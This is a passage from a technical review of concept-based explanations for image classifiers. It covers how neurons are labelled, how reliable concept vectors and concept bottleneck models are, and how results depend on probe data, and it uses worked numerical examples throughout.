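Several channels often share a label. In their experiments, Chormai and colleagues grouped such channels and gave each group a single relevance. They ranked the groups by relevance per channel so that concepts with many channels would not have an advantage. PCX could fit its prototypes to relevances grouped in the same way.

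Network Dissection can't find a concept that nobody has outlined. CLIP-Dissect doesn't need outlines and works with any list of words and any collection of images (Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues, 2025, *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs*). CLIP scores how well each word fits each image, and each neuron gets the word whose scores best match its activations. For example, if a neuron responds to the first two of four images, and CLIP scores "water" highest for the same two, "water" is a good match. SemanticLens (2025), by some of the developers of PCX, starts from a neuron's reference images. It averages their CLIP vectors into one vector for the neuron, which researchers can compare with the vector for any word. In both methods, CLIP's mistakes can end up in the labels.

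### Concept induction

A third way to label neurons uses logic instead of a second neural network. In *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues trained a network to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets, and examined a late layer of 64 neurons. For each neuron, they divided 1,370 photographs into those that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activated it to at most 20%. People had already listed the objects in these photographs. A program then searched a hierarchy of about two million categories, taken from Wikipedia, for the one that best separated the two groups. For one neuron, it chose "cross walk".

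The program ranks labels by coverage, which is the share of all examples that a label classifies correctly. Coverage can be misleading when most examples are negative. With 10 positive and 990 negative examples, a label that fits no photograph has a coverage of 0.99. This may be why some neurons got odd labels with near-perfect coverage, such as "spatula, nuts" (0.999).

Dalal and colleagues therefore tested the labels on new pictures. They searched Google Images for each label, collected up to 200 pictures, and counted the label as confirmed if at least 80% of the pictures in a test set activated the neuron. "Cross walk" passed with 89%, while "spatula, nuts" failed with 2%. They put labels from two other sources through the same test: CLIP-Dissect, and the language model GPT-4, which received the lists of objects in the positive and negative examples. Fourteen of the 64 neurons never responded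 to any picture. The results for the rest were:

| Source of the labels | Neurons with a confirmed label | Different labels among them | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | cross walk; mountain, bushes |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 | bathroom; highways |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 14 | kitchen; street scene |

GPT-4 has the most confirmed labels, but most of them name a whole scene, often one of the ten classes. Explaining that a picture is a kitchen because the "kitchen" neuron responded isn't much use. CLIP-Dissect did worst, and its rejected labels include "mississauga". However, the developers of the concept induction method ran this comparison, and they describe the 80% cutoff as somewhat arbitrary.

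The bigger weakness is that a neuron can pass by responding to almost everything. The "central reservation" neuron responded to 96% of pictures of central reservations and to 85% of the others. Of the 20 neurons that concept induction labelled successfully, 13 responded to more than half of the other pictures. (The tables define a response as more than 80% of the neuron's maximum. But elsewhere Dalal and colleagues report that the "central reservation" neuron exceeds even 40% for only about 20% of other pictures, so the percentages probably count any activation above zero.)

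A further test on held-out pictures found that in 19 of the 20 cases, the neuron's activations were significantly higher for pictures of its label than for other pictures. The exception was "building". This shows that the labels are related to what the neurons respond to, but a statistically significant difference can be too small to identify a concept in a single photograph.

Dalal and colleagues also estimate an error margin for each label. For example, about 12% of pictures without a buffet activate the "buffet" neuron to more than 20% of its maximum. They conclude that at most about 12% of buffet detections are wrong, but the 12% is a share of the pictures without a buffet, not of the detections. If 1% of pictures show a buffet, more than nine in ten detections will be wrong, even if the neuron responds to every buffet.

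### Neurons with several meanings

Better labels would not solve the problem if a neuron responds to several unrelated things. Channel 328 in the PCX experiments had reference images of spider webs, but it was also relevant for cartons. Dreyer and colleagues think the likely cause was the writing on the boxes or the watermark. "Thin lines" would be a better name than "spider web", but it still wouldn't show whether the picture contained a web, writing or a watermark.

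Some combinations of neurons can identify a concept that no single neuron identifies. Suppose one neuron responds to water and blue awnings, and another responds to water and snow. Water gives the activations (2, 2), an awning (2, 0) and snow (0, 2). If someone labels the first neuron "water", PCX will report awnings as water, and labelling the second would do the same for snow. But the sum of the two activations is 4 for water and 2 for the others, so a threshold of 3 separates water from both.

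The scene classifier shows the same pattern. Concept induction labelled one of its neurons "fire hydrant", but only 6% of fire hydrant pictures activated it, compared with 13% of other pictures. Dalal and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on all 64 activations, and it was 92.5% accurate at telling whether test pictures contained a fire hydrant. Some of that accuracy may come from the style of pictures that a web search returns. Still, the layer seems to contain much more information about fire hydrants than that neuron alone, which is a good reason to use concept vectors.

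### Replacing neurons with concept vectors

The equations behind PCX already allow this. Dreyer and colleagues write the activations as

a = Uν

where each column of the matrix U is a concept vector, and ν lists how much of each concept the activations contain. In the published experiments, each column stands for one neuron, so ν is simply a. They chose neurons for simplicity and because neurons reproduce the activations exactly. To ask about human-defined concepts, a researcher would put their concept vectors in the columns.

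Only some concept vectors are suitable. The equation builds the activations up from concepts, so each column should describe what its concept adds to the layer. A difference of averages does this better than a linear classifier's vector, as the brightness example showed.

A harder problem is that concepts overlap. Suppose a photograph has the activations (3, 2), and the vector for "water" is (1, 0). If water is the only concept, the best fit gives it a weight of 3 and leaves (0, 2) unexplained. Now add a second concept, "lake", with the vector (1, 1). The only combination that produces the activations is

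(3, 2) = 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1)

so the weight of water falls from 3 to 1. Nothing about the photograph or the classifier has changed. "Lake" now accounts for the whole second activation and for 2 of the 3 units of the first. If the second concept had been perpendicular to water, with the vector (0, 1), water would have kept its weight of 3. A presence score doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the concept's own vector and threshold.

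The relevance of water changes too. Suppose the flamingo score is twice the first activation plus the second, which gives 8. One unit of water adds 2 to the score, and one unit of lake adds 3. Before lake is added to the vocabulary, water has a relevance of 3 × 2 = 6, or 75% of the score. Adding lake reduces water's relevance to 1 × 2 = 2, or 25%, and gives lake the remaining 2 × 3 = 6. PCX could still compare the photograph with prototypes computed from the same vocabulary, but "more water than usual" would now mean more water than the amount of lake accounts for.

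Interpretable basis decomposition (IBD), an earlier method, divides the score differently between the same two concepts. It breaks down the class weights instead of the activations. Here the class weights, (2, 1), are the sum of the water and lake vectors, so the flamingo score is the sum of two concept scores, each the dot product of the activations and a concept vector. Water scores 3 and lake scores 5. Both methods divide up the full score of 8, but PCX gives water 2 and IBD gives it 3. A report of "25% water" is therefore incomplete unless it states the other concepts in the vocabulary and the method used to divide the score.

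Nearly identical concepts cause extreme results. If the lake vector were (1, 0.1), the weights would be −17 for water and 20 for lake, and the relevances −34 and 42. The relevances still add up to 8, but they are large and mostly cancel, and a small change in either vector would change them greatly. This could easily happen with ordinary vocabularies, since Mikriukov and colleagues found substantial overlap between "car", "truck" and "bus".

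If there are more concepts than neurons, the weights are no longer unique. With water (1, 0), lake (1, 1) and a third concept (0, 1), the activations (3, 2) could come from weights of 1 on water and 2 on lake, or 3 on water and 2 on the third concept. Preferring explanations with few concepts doesn't rule out either one, because both use two.

### What an incomplete vocabulary leaves over

In practice, the vocabulary will usually be too small. Thirty concept vectors can span at most 30 of the 512 dimensions of VGG-16's last convolutional layer, so most activations will have an unexplained remainder. In the example with only water, the remainder is (0, 2), and it contributes 2 of the 8 points in the flamingo score.

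The size of the remainder doesn't show how much it matters for the prediction. Suppose the flamingo score were four times the second activation, so that the score is again 8. Water would still have a weight of 3 and account for 69% of the squared length of the activation vector. But its relevance would be 0, and the remainder would contribute the entire score. PCX would need to report both the weight and the relevance, or a reader could take a relevance of 0 to mean that there was no water.

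Kůr and colleagues prove a limit on how much of the prediction can be lost. If a change of size 1 in the activations changes the output of the rest of the network by at most L, then leaving out a remainder of size r changes the output by at most L × r. For a class score computed directly from the activations, L is the length of the vector of class weights. In the last example, the limit is 4 × 2 = 8, which equals the remainder's contribution. With the original class weights, (2, 1), the limit is about 4.5, but the actual loss is 2. In their experiments just before the final layer of ResNet-50, the typical loss was about a quarter of the limit.

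They note that their guarantees don't directly cover separately trained concept detectors, which provide no way to rebuild the activations. The matrix U would make that possible, but even a perfect reconstruction doesn't show that the column labelled "water" represents water.

The remainder should at least appear in the explanation. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023), which uses discovered concepts, treats everything perpendicular to them as one further concept, so that nothing is lost. PCX could do the same. Without the remainder, its percentages would add up to 100% over the named concepts alone, and water would get 100% in the example where it contributed 6 of the 8 points. If PCX included it and nobody had listed "watermark", the prototype for "carton" might show an unusually large remainder. Someone would then have a reason to look for the cause, although PCX couldn't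 name it.

However, a missing concept doesn't go entirely into the remainder. When "lake" was missing from the vocabulary, two units of it went to "water", raising its weight from 1 to 3. A small remainder therefore doesn't mean that the relevances of the named concepts are right.

A small vocabulary would let PCX estimate its prototypes from fewer training images. With 30 concepts and a remainder, a prototype's covariance matrix would have 496 different entries instead of 131,328. The bird species would still have too few images to estimate these entries, but a class with a thousand might have enough.

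No published study seems to have run PCX on human-defined concept vectors. Chormai and colleagues come closest. To compare IBD with their own method, they passed relevance through IBD's labelled concept vectors, corrected for the overlap between them, and kept a remainder. But they didn't build prototypes from the results, and they note that this version doesn't guarantee positive relevances. PCX's results for recognising unusual predictions all come from neurons, and a set of concepts chosen by people might leave out the features that make a prediction unusual.

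## How often is a concept reported as present really there?

In one common kind of explanation, the concept reported as most important is present about half the time. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the benchmark study with the redstart example, found that the concept a post-hoc concept bottleneck model ranked highest for its prediction was present in only 49.3% of the test photographs.

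The photographs come from CUB, a collection of about 11,800 pictures of 200 bird species, annotated with 112 concepts such as "white throat" and "hooked seabird beak". The study rebuilt the bottleneck model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues on a ResNet-18 network that already recognised these birds. Each concept vector came from an SVM fitted to 100 photographs with the concept and 100 without. The rebuilt model identified the right species 59.1% of the time, close to the 58.8% in the original paper. The network without a bottleneck was right 75.4% of the time.

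### Are the most important concepts in the picture?

The benchmark's existence metric takes the highest-ranked concepts for a photograph and computes the share that the annotators marked as present. For the redstart, the top five were "white throat", "white back", "plain head", "black throat" and "mainly white". Only "plain head" and "black throat" were right, so the photograph scores 40%. (The list gives the bird both a white throat and a black one.)

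The ranking uses each concept's contribution to the class score, which is its score multiplied by its weight for the predicted species. For comparison, the study also ranked concepts by weight alone and by score alone. The percentages of concepts that were present are:

| Ranked by | All photographs, top 1 | All photographs, top 5 | Correctly classified, top 1 | Correctly classified, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
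| Weight | 39.2 | 37.1 | 48.5 | 44.8 |
| Score | 84.3 | 77.2 | 85.4 | 80.7 |
| Contribution (weight × score) | 49.3 | 41.2 | 55.4 | 45.8 |

The results for contribution are only slightly better than chance. The 112 concepts fall into 28 groups, such as wing colour and beak shape. If a bird has one concept from each group, a concept picked at random will be present 25% of the time.

Ranking concepts by score appears to work much better, but the top concept can be correct without being informative. Raw scores aren't comparable across concepts, so a common one such as "black eyes" could come first for almost every bird and usually be right.

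Some of the absent concepts may be on the list because their absence is evidence for the class. Suppose a black-throated bird has a score of −1.5 for "white throat", and the concept's weight for redstarts is −2. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of +3 towards "redstart". The existence metric counts this as an error, since it only checks whether the bird has the concept. A reader would also take it for an error unless the explanation showed that the score was negative.

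### Do the weights match the species?

The importance metric applies to whole classes. For each concept, it computes the cosine similarity between the model's 200 weights, one per species, and the annotators' values for the same species, which range from 0 to 1. One variant replaces the weights with the average concept scores of correctly classified photographs, and another uses the product of the weights and those averages.

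The similarities computed from the weights ranged from −0.63 for black eyes to 0.64 for a solid tail pattern, and several were close to 0. The study presents the low and negative values as a sign that the explanations are unreliable. However, similarity to the weights is a poor test, because the weights can change without affecting any prediction. For example, if the annotated values of "yellow belly" for three species are 1, 0 and 0.5, and the model's weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, the cosine similarity is 0.88. Subtracting 3 from all three weights lowers every species' score by the same amount, so the model still predicts the same species for every photograph, but the similarity drops to −0.42.

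This problem is worst for concepts that most species share, because their annotated values are nearly constant. It may explain why the concept "black eyes" has a similarity of −0.63 by weight but 0.82 by average score.

### Is the concept in the right place?

To test whether concepts were located correctly, the study made a heatmap for each one by adding up the network's last feature maps, weighted by the concept vector. CUB doesn't include outlines of the concepts, but it gives the centre of each of 12 body parts. The study matched 89 of the concepts to these parts and checked whether the matching part's centre fell within the brightest region of the heatmap.

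A region covering a twelfth of the picture contained the centre of the correct part of the bird for 13.3% of the top-ranked concepts. This rose to 33.4% for a region covering a quarter of the picture and 59.0% for one covering half. Randomly placed regions of these sizes would contain a given point 8.3%, 25% and 50% of the time. Even this small advantage might come from photographers' habit of putting the bird in the middle. One heatmap for "grey leg" covered a nuthatch's whole body, and one for "blue crown" highlighted the area around a leg.

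Matching concepts to body parts was partly guesswork, by the study's own account, and this kind of bottleneck model wasn't designed to produce heatmaps. A poor result for location is therefore weaker evidence against the model than a poor result for existence. The benchmark also covers only one dataset and one network.

### Accurate classification with random concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues (2026) tested whether a post-hoc bottleneck model needs meaningful concept scores to choose among 200 species with 59% accuracy. They replaced the concept vectors with random ones, kept these fixed, and trained only the final layer. Their study uses "faithful" to mean concept accuracy.

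Accuracy rose with the number of random vectors on CUB, Elements (a dataset of synthetic shapes) and two collections of everyday pictures, and approached the accuracy of the network without a bottleneck. Models with real concepts did only slightly better than models with the same number of random vectors.

To see why this works, take a layer with two neurons and a photograph with activations (3, 2). Suppose the original flamingo score is twice the first activation plus the second, which gives 8. Now choose two arbitrary vectors, (1, 2) and (3, −1), and compute a score for each:

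s₁ = 1 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 7

s₂ = 3 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 7

Together, the two scores determine both activations. The first activation is always (s₁ + 2s₂) / 7 and the second is (3s₁ − s₂) / 7. The final layer can therefore reproduce the flamingo score for any photograph by computing (5s₁ + 3s₂) / 7, which here gives 8 again. Labelling the scores "water" and "feather" would make this calculation look like an explanation, even though neither score means anything.

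Real layers usually have more neurons than the bottleneck has concepts, but the concept scores can still preserve all the information because neurons are often redundant. For example, if a third neuron's activation always equals the sum of the first two, two random scores still determine all three. In general, if the activations vary in only m independent directions, m random scores are almost always enough to recover them exactly.

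The activations of trained networks don't fit this description perfectly. There is evidence that they lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. The number of random scores needed to preserve the distances between points on such a surface grows in proportion to its number of dimensions, but only logarithmically with the number of neurons. A curved surface may require a more complex final classifier, though. Schmalwasser and colleagues also trained a linear decoder to rebuild the activations from the random scores, and its error fell steadily as they added more scores.

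The same mechanism may affect models with real concept vectors. Training adjusts the final layer to predict the right species, whatever the concept scores mean, so it can give "white throat" a large weight because that score carries useful information about something else. This would help explain why the concepts with the highest contributions were absent so often in the bird benchmark. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes what seems to be the same weakness, a "linearity problem" that causes recent models to bypass the concepts entirely.

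In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested models whose concept labels come from vision-language models. When limited to CUB's 112 concepts, the models recognized species less well than in the original papers, which used up to ten thousand generated concepts. The researchers suspect that a large vocabulary passes more information about the class to the final layer, even if the concepts are meaningless.

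Debole and colleagues also measured this leakage directly. For the concepts whose true labels were least related to the class, they compared how well a simple classifier could predict the class from those labels and from the model's scores. If the classifier predicts better from the scores, the scores carry information that the concepts don't. On a scale from 0 to 1, leakage in a model predicting celebrities' gender from face photographs was 0.41 when people labelled the concepts and 0.92 when the object detector Grounding DINO did.

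### A dataset with known answers

Schmalwasser and colleagues measured concept accuracy directly on Elements, a dataset from *Explaining Explainability* in which every object's colour, shape and texture are known. The simple version has three colours, four shapes and three textures, which makes 10 concepts and 36 combinations, such as "red striped square". The study's figure for random guessing, 1 in 36, matches this version.

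The network was trained to recognise objects in pictures with several objects. The bottleneck models had to classify pictures with only one. Some of the bottleneck models' concept vectors came from similar single-object pictures, and others came from different pictures with the same concepts. A second group of models was trained on single-object pictures labelled by a vision-language model.

For each model, the study compared two ways of getting from concept scores to a class. One was a final layer trained in the usual way. The other was the correct rule, by which red, striped and square make a red striped square. Readers of an explanation apply the same rule when they take the concepts at their word. The accuracies, in percent, were:

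| Source of the concept vectors or labels | Concepts, on the task | Class, trained final layer | Class, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects (same as the task) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70 | 100 | 99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89 | 100 | 85 |
| Visually different images | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| True labels, 25% of them randomly wrong | 98 | 100 | 98 |
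| CLIP labels | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| DINOv3 labels | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO labels | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The trained final layer was almost perfectly accurate in every case, so its accuracy doesn't show how the models differ. The layer can compensate for wrong scores if they are consistently wrong. For example, if the "red" score is high for blue objects and the "blue" score is high for red ones, the layer learns to swap them.

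The visually different images included abstract patterns. Vectors learned from them were 98% accurate on other images of the same kind, so a test on held-out probe images would not have revealed a problem. Their accuracy on the task was 77%, and applying the correct rule gave only 21% of the classes correctly.

### How 85% concept accuracy can go with 4% class accuracy

With Grounding DINO's labels, the concept scores were 85% accurate, but the correct rule was hardly better than guessing. One reason is that 85% is only 15 points better than always answering "absent", which is right 70% of the time because every object has exactly three of the ten concepts.

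The other reason is that concept accuracy averages over ten separate questions, while the class depends on getting the colour, shape and texture all right. Suppose a model misses one of the three concepts in half of the pictures and two in the other half, and makes no other mistakes. It averages 1.5 wrong answers out of ten, so its concept accuracy is 85%, but it doesn't describe any object completely.

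Even then, guessing the missing properties would give the right class for about a fifth of the pictures. The actual figure was 4%, so the scores probably often pointed to a wrong colour, shape or texture rather than just leaving that property undetermined.

Vectors from pictures in which several objects all had the concept were only 70% accurate, no better than always answering "absent", but the correct rule applied to their scores still got 99% of the classes right. The vectors were probably right and the thresholds wrong. Suppose each red object adds 1 to the score for "red". If the probe pictures contain either four red objects or none, a threshold of 2 separates them perfectly, but a picture with one red object scores 1 and counts as "not red". Its score for "red" is still higher than its scores for "green" and "blue", so a rule that compares scores finds the right colour. This could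 also explain why CLIP and DINOv3 did better with the correct rule than their concept accuracies suggest.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also compared each learned vector with the vector obtained from the true labels, but this similarity can be low even when the scores are accurate. Vectors learned from labels with 25% random errors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.02 to the true-label vectors, although their scores were 98% accurate. This can happen because vectors can differ greatly in directions in which the activations never vary. For example, if the third of three neurons always has an activation of 0, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 50) give every picture the same score, but their cosine similarity is 0.02.

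### Why random label errors do less harm

A model trained on labels that were wrong 25% of the time answered correctly 98% of the time, because the errors were random and gave it no false pattern to learn. Pictures with the concept have an average label of 0.75 instead of 1, and pictures without it average 0.25 instead of 0. The model's scores for the two groups move closer together, but a threshold of 0.5 still separates them. This requires enough pictures for the errors to average out.

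Systematic errors depend on what is in the picture. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a labeller that reports a boat whenever a picture shows water. If 30 of 100 pictures show water, and 10 of those also show a boat, the labeller is wrong about 20 pictures, fewer than the 25 that random errors would produce. But the model can reproduce these labels perfectly by detecting water, and then two in three of the boats it reports will be wrong, even if the same labeller labels more pictures.

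According to the study, training on imperfect labels leads to the same concept vector as training on the true ones if, for every neuron, the label error times the neuron's activation averages zero across the pictures. The label error is the assigned label minus the true label. In the boat example, the errors all occur in pictures with water, so the average isn't zero for a neuron that responds to water.

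The condition is stricter than a yes-or-no answer requires. Randomly flipped labels don't quite meet it, because a flip always causes an error of −1 when the concept is present and +1 when it is absent, so the errors are related to any neuron that responds to the concept. But these errors only pull the scores towards the middle.

Schmalwasser and colleagues measured how systematic a labeller's errors are by correlating them with each neuron's activations. The errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO all showed significant correlations on Elements and for the first 50 concepts in CUB. Randomly flipped labels showed no more significant correlations than chance would produce.

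They also propose using the average correlation to choose between labellers, but their own results don't support this. Grounding DINO had the lowest average on Elements, at 0.142, followed by CLIP at 0.152 and DINOv3 at 0.155. By the correct rule, Grounding DINO was by far the worst and DINOv3 the best. The measure also requires true labels, and anyone with enough of them could use them to train the concept vectors.

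### Predicting the error from the distance between datasets

When the concept vectors come from a separate probe dataset, its labels may be perfect, but its pictures may look different from those in the task. Schmalwasser and colleagues estimate the resulting error from how easily the two kinds of picture can be told apart. They train a linear classifier to decide from the activations whether a picture belongs to the probe dataset or the task. If it is wrong in a fraction ε of cases, the distance between the datasets is

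d = 2 × (1 − 2ε)

If the classifier can only guess, ε is 0.5 and the distance is 0. If it makes no mistakes, the distance is 2.

A theorem from 2010 links this distance, d, to concept accuracy. The concept error rate on the task is at most the error rate on the probe dataset plus d / 2, plus a term for the limited number of pictures and another for how well a single concept vector can work on both datasets. This bound is usually too loose to be useful by itself. If the classifier that tells the two datasets apart is wrong 10% of the time, d is 1.6, so d / 2 alone adds 80 percentage points to the bound.

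The distance worked well for comparing probe datasets on Elements. The study paired each of the four kinds of probe picture with every kind, including itself, and measured how much the error rate changed within each pair. This change had a correlation above 0.9 with the distance. Researchers could therefore use the distance to choose between probe datasets before they have any concept labels for the task.

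The evidence from real photographs is weaker. The correlation was above 0.85 for CUB and the outlined images in Broden, but two datasets allow only four pairings, and two of those compare a dataset with itself. The theorem is informative here only if a concept means the same thing in both datasets, and the concepts didn't match exactly. For example, the study treated "upperparts" in CUB as the same concept as "body" in Broden.

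The distance between two datasets can also be large when the concept vector works equally well on both. A classifier might tell the datasets apart by their backgrounds, even if the concept looks the same in both.

### From synthetic shapes to photographs

Grounding DINO's 4% is probably close to a worst case, because the model was trained on natural photographs, while Elements consists of geometric shapes on a white background. It labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but often missed the other concepts, which Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute to the difference in images.

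Debole and colleagues compared the labels from three vision-language models with existing annotations for photographs of birds (CUB), photographs of celebrities' faces (CelebA) and computer-generated scenes with simple 3D objects (Shapes3d). Each cell gives the average precision and then the average sensitivity:

| Labeller | Birds | Faces | 3D objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.32 / 0.30 |
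| Grounding DINO | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.64 |
| LLaVA | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.13 / 0.13 |

Grounding DINO labelled concepts excellently on birds and very poorly on synthetic objects. But its precision on faces was only 0.56, so natural photographs don't guarantee good labels. Debole and colleagues suggest that label quality also depends on whether the labeller's training data included closely matching concepts. A model built on Grounding DINO's face labels still predicted gender with an F1 of 0.98.

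Absent concepts can be reported as present even when the labels are good and the pictures match the model's task. In the bird benchmark, the concept vectors came from annotated photographs of the same species that the model had to classify, but half of the top-ranked concepts were absent from the images. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* attributes this partly to concepts that naturally occur together. For example, a vector for "hooves" can respond to a cow whose feet are hidden.

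## How much does the answer depend on the examples and layer chosen?

Two researchers can test whether the same classifier finds stripes in the same photograph and get different answers, because each has to collect striped and unstriped pictures and pick a layer. These choices affect the concept vector and therefore the presence score. Adding pictures reduces the random part of the variation but not the rest.

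### Redrawing the random pictures

The pictures without the concept are usually a random sample of the classifier's training images, because these need no labelling. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how much a concept vector changes when only this sample changes. They measured the change by summing the variances of the vector's entries over repeated samples.

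For logistic regression, the total variance provably falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. Doubling N therefore cuts the variance by about half. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so halving the error takes about four times as many random pictures. Similar results have been derived for SVMs, differences of means and concept activation regions.

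They tested this on images, text, personal records and vision-language models. For each N from 10 to 300, they computed 50 vectors, and they repeated the whole experiment ten times. They then fitted a curve of the form a/N + b to the variances, where b is the part that doesn't shrink. For stripes, zigzags and dots in one layer of ResNet-50, the fitted curves give these variances:

| Method | N = 10 | N = 50 | N = 300 | Reduction from 10 to 300 |
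|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 95% |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 86% |
| SVM | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 37% |

The 1/N rule describes the difference of means well, but most of the SVM's variance is in the constant b. Going from 50 to 300 random pictures reduces it by only 9%. This fits the FastCAV comparison, in which SVM vectors also varied widely between random sets. The SVM's partly random optimiser may be to blame, or 300 pictures may be too few for the theory to apply. For a stable vector, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means with as many random pictures as the computing budget allows. (TCAV scores are a different matter, because their variance often stops falling.)

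Adding random pictures can also change the answer by shifting the scores. In logistic regression, the constant term adjusts to the proportion of positive examples, so it falls roughly like −log N as the number of random pictures, N, grows and the number of concept examples stays the same. Going from 50 to 500 random pictures lowers every score by about 2.3, so a picture that scored +1 would score −1.3 and count as "absent". A researcher who adds random pictures to stabilise the vector therefore has to set the threshold again. The midpoint between two averages doesn't have this problem.

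### The concept examples vary too

Random pictures are cheap, but a typical concept in Broden has only about 50 examples. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, derive what this means for the difference of means. If the two groups have averages μ₁ and μ₀, covariances Σ₁ and Σ₀, and n₁ and n₀ pictures, then over repeated samples the vector has

mean = μ₁ − μ₀

covariance = Σ₁ / n₁ + Σ₀ / n₀

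Each group contributes its variance, divided by its number of pictures, to the variance of each entry in the vector. Suppose both neurons in the stripes example have a variance of 1 and vary independently. With 50 pictures in each group, each entry has a variance of 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04. With 5,000 unstriped pictures, the variance is still 0.0202, because the 50 striped pictures still contribute 0.02.

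A test that redraws only the unstriped pictures therefore makes the vector look more stable than it is, and the effect is large in a layer with many neurons. Suppose a layer has 512 independent neurons, each with a variance of 1, the true averages of the two groups are 4 units apart, and each group has 50 pictures. Two vectors have an average cosine similarity of about 0.72 if a researcher redraws only the unstriped pictures, but about 0.44 if the researcher redraws both groups. Each vector would still rank a striped picture above an unstriped one about 97% of the time, because the errors are spread over hundreds of directions that have little to do with stripes.

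This uncertainty also affects the score of a single picture. The picture with activations (2.5, 4) scored +1 for stripes. With two neurons and 50 pictures in each group, that score has a standard deviation of 0.64, so about 6% of repetitions would put the picture on the other side of the boundary. That share falls to 1.4% with 500 unstriped pictures and to 1.0% with 5,000. Reducing it much further would require more striped pictures.

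The score is this uncertain partly because the picture is unusual. Its second activation is 4, while both groups average 1, so a small error in the vector's second entry changes the score a lot. The average striped picture, at (3, 1), has a score of 2 with a standard deviation of only 0.28. A single accuracy figure for a concept vector doesn't show this difference in uncertainty between the two pictures.

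Wenkmann and Garreau also found that vectors generally became more stable with more concept examples. They point out that a larger set doesn't help if its pictures represent the concept badly.

### What the concept is compared with

More pictures can't correct a biased choice of negatives. Suppose the researcher takes the unstriped pictures from another collection, where they are much brighter, so that their average activations are (1, 3) instead of (1, 1). The striped pictures are the same as before, with an average of (3, 1). The vector is now (3, 1) − (1, 3) = (2, −2), the midpoint is (2, 2), and the constant b that puts the boundary there is 0. The picture with activations (2.5, 4) scores

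2 × 2.5 − 2 × 4 + 0 = −3

The photograph scored +1 before the change, so the answer has gone from "present" to "absent" even though the photograph, the classifier and the examples of stripes are the same. Adding more bright unstriped pictures would only bring the vector closer to (2, −2).

The new vector would look better than the old one if tested on held-out pictures from the same two collections. If both neurons again have a variance of 1 and vary independently, the new vector is 92% accurate on these pictures, because brightness helps to separate the groups. The old vector was 84% accurate on its own held-out pictures. But on the original mixture of striped and unstriped pictures, the new vector is only 71% accurate and classifies half of the unstriped ones as striped.

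Schnoor and colleagues call the choice of non-concept examples "rather arbitrary" and say earlier work largely overlooked it. Some researchers use random noise instead of photographs, as Schnoor and colleagues did in an experiment on the concept "blue". A vector that separates blue pictures from noise might partly detect whether its input is a photograph. In a skin cancer task, *Explaining Explainability* found that the choice of negative examples can substantially change what a concept vector means.

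A random sample of training images avoids an obvious bias like brightness, but some of the images may contain the concept. If a fifth of the "unstriped" pictures have stripes, their average moves from (1, 1) to (1.4, 1). The difference vector becomes (1.6, 0), which still points the right way, but the boundary on the first neuron moves from 2 to 2.2. The detector then misses more striped pictures than it should.

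The positive examples can also bias the vector. *Explaining Explainability* describes vectors that depend on where the concept appears in the image. If the stripes in the probe dataset are always on the left, the vector can come to represent stripes on the left and give lower scores to stripes on the right.

### One classifier, two probe datasets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues showed how much the explanation of a real classifier can change with the probe dataset. They explained a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images). Both datasets are part of Broden, so many studies would have used them together.

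The preprint *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) compares vectors learned from two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both. On its own dataset, the ADE20k vector for water ranked a picture with water above one without it 95.2% of the time, and the Pascal vector did so 94.6% of the time on its own. Yet the cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.078, which makes them almost perpendicular. The average similarity for all 32 concepts was 0.087, and the highest, for "ceiling", was 0.267.

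The two water vectors could still agree about a photograph despite their low similarities. Sampling error alone brought the similarity down to 0.44 in the example with 512 neurons, and Schmalwasser and colleagues found accurate vectors at even lower similarities. Comparing two vectors from separate halves of ADE20k would have provided a baseline, and testing each vector on the other dataset would have measured the disagreement directly. The later experiment on Elements included such a test, and accuracy fell.

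Network Dissection also gave different results with the two datasets. Of the 123 neurons that got a label from both, 69 got clearly different labels according to the preprint (60 according to the published text). One neuron was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues rejected the explanation that such neurons respond to both things, because only 7 of the 69 reached the usual overlap threshold for both labels. But a neuron can't overlap much with outlined pool tables in a dataset that has few or none, so some of these neurons may still respond to both.

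Part of the difference comes from how often the concepts occur. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but 0.5% of the ADE20k images. When Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a simple model that predicts the classifier's answers from the true concept labels, "dog" was among the top concepts for corn fields with Pascal but not with ADE20k. The scenes also look different. Bedroom images in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while those in ADE20k show the whole room.

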